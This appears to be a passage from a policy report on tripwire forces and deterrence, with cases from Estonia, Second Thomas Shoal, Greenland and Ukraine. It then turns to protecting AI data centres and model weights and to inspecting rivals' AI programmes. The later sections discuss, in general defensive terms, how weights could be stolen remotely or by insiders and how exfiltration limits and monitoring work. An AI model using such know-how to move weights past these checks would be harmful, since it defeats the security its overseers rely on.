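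It is also unclear whether the troops frightened Moscow. Howard cites the Russian academic Nikolay Mezhevich, who argued in August 2025 that NATO had turned the region into a potential theatre of war and that Russia had to respond. This doesn't show that Russia was afraid, because an aggressor looking for a pretext would publish such an article too. Better evidence is that Russia sent units based near the Estonian border to fight in Ukraine, which it is unlikely to have done if it had expected NATO to attack from Estonia.

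The American part of the force has become less certain. In June 2026, after Washington had announced some changes to troop levels, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a review of American troops in Europe. Deni (2026), in *Troop cuts in Europe*, argued that the changes had unnerved allies and might have emboldened Moscow, and that Washington could still use the cuts as a bargaining chip with Russia. That may be sensible diplomacy, but a garrison that a government would trade away does not strongly commit that government to fight. Reiter makes the same objection to tripwires in general. A cut elsewhere in Europe could matter to the Baltic states even if no American troops left them, because the battlegroups there depend on reinforcements.

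### A grounded ship at Second Thomas Shoal

In 1999 the Philippine navy deliberately ran the *Sierra Madre*, an old American landing ship, aground on Second Thomas Shoal. The reef is in the Spratly Islands, a little under 200 kilometres from the Philippine island of Palawan. China had occupied nearby Mischief Reef a few years earlier, and the Philippines wanted to avoid losing another. A few marines, often fewer than a dozen, have lived on the rusting ship ever since. They couldn't hold it for long against the Chinese navy. But it is still a commissioned warship, and the United States has repeatedly said that its 1951 defence treaty with the Philippines covers armed attacks on Philippine forces and public vessels anywhere in the South China Sea.

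An assault on the ship would kill or capture Filipinos, putting heavy pressure on Manila to respond. Washington would be under less pressure because no Americans serve on board, but an attack could still raise the question of its obligations under its defense treaty with the Philippines.

China has pressured the boats that supply the ship but has not stormed the ship itself. It first blocked the boats, and later sprayed them with water cannon and collided with them. In the worst clash, on 17 June 2024, Chinese coast guards armed with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats, punctured them and seized rifles, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

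Less than three weeks earlier, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had warned that if a Chinese act wilfully killed a Filipino, it would be very close to an act of war. The June clash was violent, but nobody died. One of Marcos's senior officials suggested that it was probably a misunderstanding or an accident, but the defence secretary contradicted him, calling it a deliberate and illegal use of force. Manila did not invoke the treaty. K, the penalty for letting a step pass, may be large when a sailor dies but fairly small when one is injured, and a rival that knows this can do a great deal to disrupt a supply line without killing anyone.

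China and the Philippines reached a provisional arrangement on supply missions in July 2024, though they disagreed publicly about its terms. Missions continued under it through 2025 without another clash as serious as the one in June 2024. But Chinese vessels stayed close by, and in August 2025 the Philippine military reported that some small Chinese boats carried mounted weapons.

Scarborough Shoal, farther north, had no such ship, and China took effective control of it after a standoff in 2012. The contrast fits Altman's finding that states tend to seize places without garrisons, but it is only one pair of reefs. China may also think it can wait. The *Sierra Madre* is corroding, and if Chinese ships can keep out enough repair materials, the hull may eventually become uninhabitable without an attack. China's restraint is therefore poor evidence that its aims are limited, and it doesn't show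 whether Beijing worries more about the marines, the American treaty or a wider quarrel with its neighbours.

### Do American forces in the first island chain deter or provoke China?

The Philippines is part of the first island chain, the line of islands off East Asia that also includes Japan and Taiwan. The 2026 US National Defense Strategy, which counts South Korea as part of the chain, commits the American military to a "strong denial defense" along it.

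Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a research organisation that favours a more limited American military role, opposes the policy. She argues that the United States has limited interests in the region, and that it should end its security commitments to the countries of the first island chain and withdraw to the second, which lies farther out in the Pacific and is easier to defend. In October, Blane and Rose replied in *Strength vs. Confrontation* (2026) that withdrawal would risk Chinese domination of the region, economic upheaval and war.

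Blane and Rose draw mainly on the 1950s. They blame the Korean War on Washington's failure to protect South Korea. Washington had also, they say, pressed the South to build only a lightly armed army because it feared provoking a war. By contrast, they write, the United States committed itself to Taiwan with the Seventh Fleet and later with a defence treaty that deterred further Chinese escalation.

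The claim about the treaty is too strong. The United States signed the treaty with Taiwan in December 1954, and China captured Yijiangshan the next month. The treaty protected Taiwan but did not expressly cover that island, so it may have deterred an invasion of Taiwan while China continued to advance where there were no American ships or promises of defense. Korea is also hard to use as a guide. South Korea lacked an American promise, American combat troops and a capable army of its own all at once, so planners can't determine from its example which of these would have been enough.

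RAND's finding that light ground forces were associated with more disputes gives the critics some support, though it relied heavily on Japan. A denial force might alarm Beijing more than a tripwire would, since missiles that can sink an invasion fleet may also be able to hit Chinese ports. But moving U.S. troops back while still promising to defend the same countries could be worse, and would be a serious risk if Gartzke and Kagotani are right that forces stationed nearby invite challenges. Kavanagh's proposal avoids this risk by ending the promises as well, so her dispute with Blane and Rose is largely about how much Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines are worth to the United States, which research on deterrence can't settle.

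### Greenland: a small force facing an ally

In January 2026 several European governments sent soldiers to Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, while the US president was threatening to take it over. American forces had just captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the White House said that using the military to acquire Greenland was "always an option". Fortune (2026) reported that Danish officials were baffled because a 1951 agreement already let the United States build and operate military facilities on the island.

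Denmark announced its deployment to Greenland on 14 January. France sent about 15 mountain soldiers and Germany a reconnaissance team of 13, according to Mishra's *European troops arrive in Greenland as disagreement with US continues* (2026). Sweden sent three officers, Norway and Finland two each, and the Netherlands and Britain one each, according to The Express Tribune (2026). These seven countries sent about 37 people in total. Euromaidan Press' *First time ever* (2026) puts Denmark's own reinforcement at about 350 soldiers.

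#### An exercise or a tripwire?

The deployment to Greenland was officially an exercise called Arctic Endurance. According to the Danish Ministry of Defence's *The Danish Armed Forces expand their presence and continue exercises in Greenland*, it was meant to train troops in Arctic conditions and strengthen NATO's presence there. The troops might practise guarding infrastructure, helping the police and receiving allied forces. *European troops arrive in Greenland as talks with US highlight 'disagreement'* (Burrows, Ciobanu and Niemann, 2026) reported that the deployment was meant to show President Trump that he did not need to take Greenland, because NATO could protect it. European military officials did not suggest that they were trying to deter the United States.

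Some outside experts disagreed. The political scientist Steve Saideman, quoted in Newser's *European Troops Arrive in Greenland*, called the deployment a tripwire "to try to deter Donald Trump". Marc Jacobsen of the Royal Danish Defence College also thought it was partly meant to deter American military action.

In March the Danish broadcaster DR published an investigation that supports them. It drew on 12 high-level sources and a military order dated 13 January, according to Fox News' *Denmark secretly prepared to blow up Greenland's runways to stop U.S. aircraft*. Danish troops had brought blood for treating the wounded, and explosives to destroy the runways at Nuuk and Kangerlussuaq if American aircraft tried to land. Egger (2026), in *Explosives and blood reserves*, summarises the aim of the joint deployment as making a sudden annexation as unattractive as possible. Ukrainian News' *Denmark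 deploying troops and preparing to blow up airstrips in Greenland* adds that the sources had no intelligence that the United States was preparing an attack. Neither the Danish nor the Greenlandic government had commented on the investigation when the first reports appeared.

If DR's account is accurate, the deployment combined denial, through preparations to blow up a runway, with something closer to a tripwire. The French and German soldiers could hardly have affected the fighting, but they would have brought their own governments into the quarrel. The blood supplies suggest that the Danes expected to fight, which would have made it harder for American troops to copy the Argentine method of capturing a garrison without killing anyone. But the preparations were secret, so they could not have deterred Washington unless American intelligence knew of them, just as the undisclosed advisers on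 Quemoy could not have deterred Mao.

The force also lacked some features of a good tripwire. Greenland is so large that American troops could easily have avoided 37 Europeans, and the United States already had a base at Pituffik in the north-west. No European army could have recovered the island by force. The larger response would have been mostly political and economic. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, had already warned that an American attack would mean the end of NATO.

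#### What the deployment may have changed

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, immediately said the troops would affect neither the president's decisions nor his goal of acquiring Greenland (Blackburn 2026, *European troops in Greenland will not impact Trump's takeover plans*). Her statement is weak evidence that the troops had no effect, because a government worried about the deployment would probably have said the same.

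Trump's response is harder to reconcile with indifference. The exercise angered him so much that he threatened tariffs on the allies taking part, according to The Independent's *NATO launches Arctic Sentry as it tries to move on*. In a speech at Davos on 21 January, he ruled out using force. He also withdrew the tariff threat and announced the outline of an agreement.

Trump gave up the military option within a week of the soldiers' arrival, but Brookings' *What follows President Trump’s decision to step back* (2026) attributes his decision mainly to fear of European Union economic retaliation and a falling stock market. The deployment may have contributed indirectly by provoking the tariff threat, which made European retaliation more likely and helped to unsettle investors, making the campaign more damaging for Trump. If so, it worked by provoking him into a damaging mistake. The theory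 does not expect a tripwire to work this way, and a planner could not rely on it. Trump may also never have intended to invade.

In February NATO launched Arctic Sentry, which brought Arctic Endurance and other national exercises under one label. It involved no permanent or long-term NATO deployment, and the alliance's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, coordinates it to counter Russian and Chinese influence. A mission run from the United States could hardly serve as a tripwire against it. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) nevertheless argues that the real purpose of Europe's new Arctic commitments was to make seizing Greenland more politically damaging for Washington. It also argues that the war with Iran and Trump's low approval ratings contributed to his decision to give up on acquiring Greenland. But when he arrived at NATO's Ankara summit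 in July, he said again that the United States should control the island.

#### The agreement of September 2026

The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed a new defence agreement in New York on 22 September. The official text, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, amends and supplements the 1951 agreement. The next table compares its terms with what the United States reportedly wanted in January. The January column draws on Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026).

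| Issue | Before 2026 | Reported American aims, January 2026 | Agreement of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Danish | American ownership of the island, or at least of base areas like Britain's in Cyprus | The parties reaffirm the sovereignty and territorial integrity of the Kingdom of Denmark |
| Bases | One active base, at Pituffik, with a right to build more facilities | Sovereign title to the main base, and perhaps to others | The United States may expand Pituffik and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig |
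| Limits on expansion | Washington must consult and inform Denmark and Greenland before significant changes | No limits | A joint committee considers proposals for further areas, and the parties settle the details by mutual agreement |

The agreement has no expiry date and would continue if Greenland became independent. It also bars countries outside NATO from setting up bases without the parties' consent and tightens the screening of foreign investment, according to CBS News' *Trump signs Greenland deal giving U.S. broad military authority on the island*. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the agreement gave the United States "permanent control over security and all other needs on that territory". That overstates the text, since American forces gain access but not ownership.

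The procedure for adding bases leaves some room for dispute. The United States "may establish" more, and mutual agreement applies to "implementation details". If the committee cannot agree within 90 days, the question goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers, but the article has no provision for a disagreement between ministers. Boulègue (2026), in *The Greenland Deal should instigate a new Arctic Military Architecture*, reads the article as requiring the consent of all three parties, but a future American government could argue that Denmark has already accepted the principle and may object only to the details.

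Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Denmark's followed on 19 November by 109 to none. The agreement takes effect once Denmark formally notifies Washington. According to Libnanews' *Greenland* (2026), the Danish parliament's statement that day did not announce any such notification. Mikkel Vedby Rasmussen, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, sees many signs that the deal is only a beginning, because the United States can use it to ask for more influence over security and natural resources. Știrile ProTV's *Pretențiile lui Trump legate de Groenlanda, „potolite” oficial de Parlamentul danez*, which quotes him, adds that other experts do not think the deal greatly extends American military access.

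Denmark kept its sovereignty, and the United States got bases that it could probably have negotiated under the old agreement. The 37 soldiers probably contributed little to that outcome. If Rasmussen is right, the remaining danger is that the United States, an ally whose troops are in Greenland by invitation, will make a series of requests, which a tripwire force cannot prevent.

### Ukraine: a force that depends on a ceasefire

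Britain and France have said they are willing to send troops to Ukraine, but only after a ceasefire. Russia's invasion was still under way when Howard wrote in November 2026, so the force remained a plan. British and French officials have not specified its size, according to the Atlantic Council. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has suggested a brigade of around 5,000 from each country.

The Atlantic Council describes the troops' job as monitoring a peace agreement and enforcing it, and these tasks call for different forces. Monitors can be few and lightly armed, but they have to watch the whole line, and they need both sides to let them work. A force that enforces the agreement must be ready to fight whoever breaks it.

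Ten thousand soldiers could not be a denial force by themselves. The front is more than 1,000 kilometres long, so there would be fewer than ten of them per kilometre even if all of them were at the front. Ukraine's own army, which is many times larger, would still have to stop a new offensive. British and French troops could help it with training, air defence and intelligence, but as a deterrent they would mainly be a tripwire.

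Moscow has some reason to doubt that Britain and France would go to war if their troops were attacked. Since 2022 they have armed Ukraine but declined to fight for it, and many people attribute NATO's restraint to Russia's nuclear threats. Sending soldiers to Ukraine would be new evidence of resolve, as it was when France sent troops to Chad while Libya was advancing. But sending them only after the fighting stops would show less resolve than France did in Chad, because Britain and France would be accepting the risk of a future war rather than entering a current one.

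The force's location would matter as much as its size. If the troops stay near Kyiv or in the west, Russia could seize a village in the east without meeting any of them, much as China could take a strip of northern Korea under O'Hanlon's proposal. If they are close to the line, artillery fire or a stray drone could kill some of them in the first week, and their governments would have to decide whether that counted as the attack they had promised to answer. Neither government has said publicly what it would do.

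President Vladimir Putin said in September 2025 that Russia would regard foreign troops in Ukraine as legitimate targets. He might oppose the force because it would block another invasion, because he fears Western bases, or because he wants a concession for accepting it, so his objection does not show that the force would deter him. The plan also depends on a ceasefire, so he can easily keep the troops out by refusing one. Announcing the force could therefore make a ceasefire slightly harder to reach.

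Britain may struggle to supply its share. Some analysts estimate that keeping 5,000 soldiers in Ukraine would occupy up to 20,000 once training, rest and logistics are included, or about one in seven of Britain's 147,000 full-time personnel. British defence officials have already mentioned the troops in Estonia as a possible source. The Atlantic Council warns that Russia could see even a temporary reduction there as an opportunity, and it wants France to reinforce Estonia if British soldiers leave. Otherwise, Britain would set up a new tripwire in Ukraine by weakening the one in Estonia, an ally it already has a treaty obligation to help defend.

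## Guarding data centres and model weights

No tested case of a tripwire force guarding AI assets is known, so the argument for one rests on an analogy with garrisons that guard territory. How well the analogy holds depends on the asset. A data centre, a large building full of computers, stays in one place, usually in plain view, and a rival that seizes or strikes it may kill people. A rival can copy model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, without using visible force or killing anyone, and can then run the model.

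| | Data centre | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | An attack is obvious at once | The owner may not notice a theft, or may not know who did it |
| Commitment | An attack may kill guards or staff | A theft need not kill anyone |
| Bypass | Drones can fly over the guards | A thief can work from far away, or through someone who already has access |
| Reversibility | The owner can rebuild, slowly and at great cost | The owner keeps its own copy but can't take back the thief's |

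Companies store and run their model weights in data centres, so a rival that captured a data centre might get the weights as well. Both the rival and an owner with another copy elsewhere could then run the model.

### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the next day Iran began firing drones at targets across the Gulf, including data centres run by Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS said that two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged another in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes banking apps and corporate services going down while Amazon helped customers move their data abroad.

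Iran openly threatened to hit more targets. On 11 March a news outlet affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. On 31 March the Guards threatened American companies in the region again. According to ThePrint's *US ready to thwart Iran attacks after IRGC threats to American firms* (2026), a White House official replied that the US military was prepared to "curtail any attacks by Iran" and pointed to a 90% drop in Iranian missile and drone attacks. The next day an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain, according to a Financial Times report cited in Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026).

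The White House official was promising denial, since he talked about stopping attacks rather than punishing them. Such a promise is hard to keep for a data centre, because an air defence that stops nine drones in ten may still let through one that starts a fire.

In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell's *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported the claim on the day of the attack, when nobody had independently verified it. Two weeks later a CNN article, published by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), treated the attack as established and said satellite images showed extensive damage.

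Iran also lost at least one data centre. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Washington research organisation CSIS, says a strike on 11 March hit a centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the Guards and the Iranian army. The commentary does not name the attacker. Egypt Independent says the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's strikes, but does not say which centre.

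The news reports do not identify any troops assigned to the Gulf data centres. Data centres commonly have guards, cameras, fences and vehicle barriers, and sometimes blast-proof windows, but a security consultant quoted in Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, said that missile attacks had "not been the top priority". Against drones, the Gulf sites presumably depended on the host countries' air defences and on American forces in the region.

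The United States did not mention data centres when it publicly explained its July strikes on Iran. President Trump said that American forces had hit Iran "very hard" in response to the deaths of three American soldiers. The US command for the Middle East said that its tenth consecutive night of strikes was meant to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran Targets Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain*. This fits the idea that dead soldiers give a government a stronger reason to retaliate than a burned building does. But Trump spoke before the July strike on Amazon, and the United States was already bombing Iran, so his statement is weak evidence of how it would respond to such a strike in peacetime.

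### What a garrison could have added

Soldiers at the Amazon sites would not have been needed to raise the alarm, since the fires were visible and Iran claimed the attacks. They could have helped only by making a larger American response more likely, and that response had already begun by March. In the threshold model, a rival already under attack weighs how much worse its situation would get if it hit one more target. Iran was also striking American bases in Jordan, Bahrain and Kuwait, so it was evidently willing to risk killing American soldiers, and a platoon beside a server hall would probably not have deterred it.

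The Gulf strikes are therefore poor evidence about whether a tripwire would work in peacetime, when an attack on the guards might start a war, but they do suggest how a rival could get around one. The drone in Bahrain damaged a data centre without hitting it. A rival could also warn everyone to leave before it struck, much as Argentina tried to take the Falklands without killing British soldiers. The defender would then lose only property, and might show restraint, like the players who lost a drone in Lin-Greenberg's war game.

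A garrison is better suited to preventing a seizure. A rival that wants to use the computers has to enter the building and keep it running, which it can't do from the air. If a neighbouring state invaded, or a faction took power in the host country, it would have to either leave the site alone or attack the few dozen American soldiers inside the fence. But Iran wanted to wreck the sites, and a rival with drones will usually find wrecking a site easier than occupying it.

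Destruction also reduces what the defender can gain by fighting. In Maass's model, with the penalty K added for abandoning a garrison, the defender retaliates when R < q(L + F) + K. Retaliation might recover a captured building but can't restore a burned one, so when the rival destroys the building, L, the loss already suffered, drops out and the defender retaliates only when R < qF + K.

Suppose the defender would lose 20 by retaliating and would have an even chance of preventing further losses of 10. Retaliation would then prevent a loss of 5 on average, so the defender will fight only if K exceeds 15, however valuable the destroyed building was. Soldiers matter more to the decision in such a case, because the building is no longer a reason to go to war.

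Amazon's losses show that damage to a data centre can be permanent. In September the company acknowledged that it could not restore its cloud services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, but in Bahrain it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers had not moved in time. Hindustan Times counted more than 130 services still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five at each site.

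### Do soldiers turn a data centre into a target?

One objection to posting soldiers at a data centre is that they would mark it as a military site. Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified their attacks by saying that they were aiming at data centres that supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, as News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud-computing project worth $9 billion. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington helped make the centres targets by using them for both military and civilian work.

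Iran found a reason to attack data centres in the Gulf even though no soldiers were guarding them. The American connection seems to have mattered a good deal, and stationing a platoon there would have added little to Iran's motive. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that, from Iran's point of view, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it". According to the Asia Society, all but one of the firms that the Guards named as possible targets were American. The exception was G42, the leading AI company in the UAE.

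The objection is stronger for a data centre that serves only hospitals and banks. An enemy would need an excuse to attack it, and the soldiers would provide one. Soldiers are also targets themselves in a war, so the technicians working beside them would face a danger they might otherwise have avoided. Anti-aircraft crews could bring the same danger, but they might shoot down an attacking drone.

Some companies prefer to keep the locations of their data centres secret. An Oracle executive said in October that the company was reluctant to say where all its Gulf data centres were, because it did not want "any bad actors to somehow figure it out" (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, The National, 2026). A company can't combine this secrecy with a tripwire, because soldiers can't deter a rival that doesn't know they are there, as with the undisclosed American advisers on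 Quemoy. Concealment is also unlikely to work for the largest sites. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, described data centres to EnterpriseAM as sprawling industrial structures that are "on Google Maps".

### Proposals for state protection

Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS commentary, wants the United States to announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country, and to meet the first test of that policy with decisive force. She also wants the government to share more intelligence with the companies and to consider insuring them against acts of war if private insurers won't.

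Harding sees an advantage in not specifying which companies the policy covers, because this would protect many of them while "not tying the U.S. government's hands". That is hard to reconcile with Fearon's account, in which a government makes its threat believable by tying its hands. A rival unsure whether the promise covered a small hosting company could attack that company first to test it. Washington would then have to choose between using decisive force over one small company and showing every rival that the policy had limits.

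Soldiers would make the promise clearer where they stood, but their nationality would matter. Emirati troops outside an American data centre would commit the UAE more than the United States. Private guards would do even less, since Slack's mechanism depends on a public that sees the dead as symbols of its nation. American troops would need the host's consent, and the host might reasonably worry that they would attract attacks.

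The Gulf states have so far shown more interest in denial. Officials in the UAE have raised the idea of putting drone defences beside data centres or building the centres underground. Jamming equipment and nets are among the cheaper options. An American bunker builder told Jones that building underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, twice as much as building above ground, and takes more than three years. But the computers inside are worth far more than the building. Hindustan Times gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI capacity, so even an expensive defence might be worth buying if it worked.

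The UAE is also considering spreading out its planned five-gigawatt AI campus, which would otherwise cover 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi. An enemy would then have to hit many sites to do the same damage, but the defender would have many sites to garrison. Dispersal could make the defender less willing to respond to an attack, because each site would be less valuable and so less obviously worth a war. It could also make the defender more willing, because it would still have the surviving sites to protect after a first strike.

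Owners can also move computing work elsewhere. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, has proposed contracts that would let customers move their most important AI systems to safe sites in friendly countries within minutes, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Gulf governments are exploring "digital embassies", which would keep data stored abroad under its home country's control.

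These arrangements deter by reducing what the attacker gains. If the owner could move enough work abroad to cut the rival's gain from 10 to 4, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 0.20 to about 0.09. But the owner would still lose the computers, and there may be no other site with enough spare capacity to take over a large AI model's work at short notice.

Soldiers would add less as a tripwire at home. Few people doubt that a government would respond to an open foreign attack on its own territory, so the deaths of guards would not make its threat to respond much more credible. State guards could still act as a denial force against saboteurs, as the Royal Marines on the Falklands could against a party of hijackers. Britain already has an armed police force for its civil nuclear sites, a possible model for the largest data centres.

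So far governments seem readier to give data centres a special status than to guard them. The United States includes them in one of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and Britain classed them as critical national infrastructure in 2024, according to VnEconomy's *Trung tâm dữ liệu trở thành mục tiêu quân sự mới*. That status can bring planning and regulation, but it doesn't provide guards.

### Stealing weights without a fight

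Guards at a data centre can do little about a thief who steals remotely or one who works there. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, a laboratory that the US Army protected with fences and military police. He confessed in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Britain sent him to prison, but neither Britain nor the United States attacked the Soviet Union over the theft.

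An invasion identifies itself and its author, so the threshold model could treat the chance of a response as a single number, p. For a theft it helps to split that number into three. The defender has to detect the theft, then work out who did it, then decide to respond. If each probability assumes that the step before it has succeeded, then

p = detection × attribution × willingness.

The next table applies this to an imaginary theft, using only illustrative numbers. The rival's gain of 10, its loss of 40 and the threshold of 0.20 are unchanged.

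| | Detection | Attribution | Willingness | Chance of a response | Average value of the theft to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| Better detection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| Greater willingness | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 | −6.2 |

Neither improvement alone is enough to deter the rival, but the two together are. If the attacker instead launches a missile strike and openly claims it, detection and attribution are close to certain. A willingness of 0.3 would then give a chance of response of about 0.30, which is already above the threshold. A government with the same resolve in both cases could therefore deter a strike on its data centre but fail to deter the theft of the weights inside it.

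The chance of a response can't exceed the lowest of the three numbers. If a rival thinks there is only a 15% chance that the defender would retaliate over espionage, perfect detection and attribution would still leave p at 0.15. A government that is certain to retaliate will also deter little if it rarely detects thefts. A secret monitoring system may catch thieves but can't deter those who don't know about it.

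The threshold for a theft may also be higher than 0.20. The rival's loss of 40 assumes that it ends up without the prize, as an invader might after a defeat, but a thief keeps its copy of the weights even if the defender punishes it. If the weights are still worth 10 to the rival, its net loss falls to 30 and the threshold rises to 0.25. The chance of 0.32 in the last row would still deter the rival, though by a smaller margin. The thief's advantage shrinks somewhat over time, because a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

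### Alarms without soldiers

In 1992 Gene Kim and Gene Spafford of Purdue University released Tripwire, a computer security program that warns administrators when someone has altered their files. Unlike a tripwire force, it only raises an alarm. It also detects only changes, so it might miss a thief who copied a file without altering the original. Detecting the theft of model weights requires monitoring for unusual access or data movement instead.

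An alarm of this kind can catch most thefts and still be a poor basis for retaliation. Suppose a company makes 10,000 large data transfers, of which ten are thefts, and its monitoring flags 90% of the thefts and 1% of the legitimate transfers. It will flag nine thefts and about 100 legitimate transfers, so only about 8% of its warnings will be real. The company can stop and investigate every flagged transfer, but a government could hardly threaten another state because of a single warning.

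Investigating a theft takes time, and the desire for revenge may fade in the meantime. Even a government that knows who the thief is may stay silent, because publishing the proof could reveal how it collects intelligence. And since most large states spy on one another, a victim may be reluctant to treat espionage as an act of war. All of this makes the victim less willing to retaliate, and soldiers can't easily change that, because a thief can steal the weights without killing any of them.

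Protecting weights therefore depends mostly on denial. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues, set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states' services |
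| 5 | The same services' highest-priority operations |

The study expected protection at the highest level to need years of further work and help from national security agencies.

Some AI companies later built similar distinctions into their rules. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its safety framework to recommend security roughly in line with particular RAND levels for models that reach certain capabilities. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit resembles a denial force that slows an invader until help arrives. If a model took up 1,000 gigabytes and no more than 10 could leave each hour, the company would have more than four days to notice a theft before the thief had the whole model.

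Anthropic's standard did not claim to stop state programmes that targeted the company specifically, for example by compromising an employee. A government would most want to deter these thieves, but a company can threaten them with little more than a lawsuit.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security data centres, but the standards were for military and intelligence work. A company that sells access to its model has to run it on many machines for many customers, so it can't simply keep the weights in one such building.

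## Monitoring a rival's AI development

A government that fears a rival's AI programme may want to watch it from inside, with inspectors who visit data centres or sensors that record what the chips are doing. An inspector is even easier to remove than a garrison, because the rival can put her on a plane home without hurting her. She works as a tripwire only if her government has committed to respond when the rival expels or obstructs her. Without that commitment, she can only alert her government. The same is true of a sensor, since nobody dies when a rival cuts its cable. The penalty to the defender for letting the act pass (K in the earlier example) would have to come almost entirely from the defender's earlier promises.

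### Monitors that a host can send home

The United Nations put troops in Egypt's Sinai peninsula after the Suez war of 1956 to keep Egypt and Israel apart. By May 1967 about 3,400 were stationed there, all on Egypt's side of the line because Israel had refused to admit any. On 18 May Egypt formally asked them to leave. The UN Secretary-General, U Thant, agreed the same day because he held that the force could stay only with Egypt's consent. Egyptian soldiers took over the UN post at Sharm el-Sheikh, and a few days later President Gamal Abdel Nasser closed the nearby Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June.

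The UN force was easily large enough to be a tripwire, but no government had promised to fight for it, and Egypt had it withdrawn by sending a letter. Israel had made the commitment that mattered, having warned since 1957 that it would treat a blockade of the straits as grounds for war. Nasser had an excuse for not imposing a blockade while UN soldiers held Sharm el-Sheikh, but he lost that excuse when they left.

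Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the freeze with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, and the United States and its partners then stopped sending it fuel oil. That December, North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, the last of them on the 31st, saying it needed the reactor for electricity. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

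The inspectors worked well as an alarm, since the world knew within days that the freeze was over. But nobody had promised a particular response to their expulsion, and the United States, which was preparing to invade Iraq, relied on diplomacy. The inspectors also could not see the suspected enrichment work, because it was not at the sites they monitored.

An expulsion is evidence about the rival's aims. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 monitored states plan to break the rules and that 60 of these expel their inspectors first. Of the other 900, 45 also expel their inspectors, because they suspect spying or are quarrelling about something else. A defender that sees an expulsion should then raise its estimate of the chance that the rival plans to cheat from 10% to 57%. That is a large increase, but it is still a poor reason to go to war, since 45 of the 105 states that expelled inspectors had no plan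 to cheat. Many historians doubt that Nasser had decided to fight when he asked UN peacekeepers to leave in 1967, and some think he at first wanted them to leave only part of the frontier.

An expulsion is a clearer signal of cheating if everybody knows in advance that it will bring a heavy penalty. If that persuaded all but nine of the honest states to keep their inspectors, an expulsion would raise the estimated probability of cheating to 87%. But the penalty also gives cheats a reason to keep their inspectors and move the work to another site. And a state that thinks it might later want its inspectors out would be slower to let them in.

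Monitors can help keep the peace without being a tripwire. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna studied civil-war ceasefires and found that peace lasted considerably longer where peacekeepers were present, after accounting for their tendency to go to harder cases. Small, lightly armed missions that had the parties' consent did about as well as stronger ones with authority to use force. She attributed much of the effect to factors other than military deterrence, such as reassuring each side that the other was keeping its word and stopping accidents from growing into battles. In earlier work, she found that peacekeepers also made peace last longer after wars between states.

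This is encouraging for AI inspectors, who would have no force behind them either. But the comparison is limited, because both sides in a ceasefire have at least agreed to stop fighting, and breaches are usually easy to notice. Two states competing to build more capable AI may not want to stop, and a breach might consist of a few thousand chips running a slightly different workload from the week before.

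### What inspectors and sensors could see

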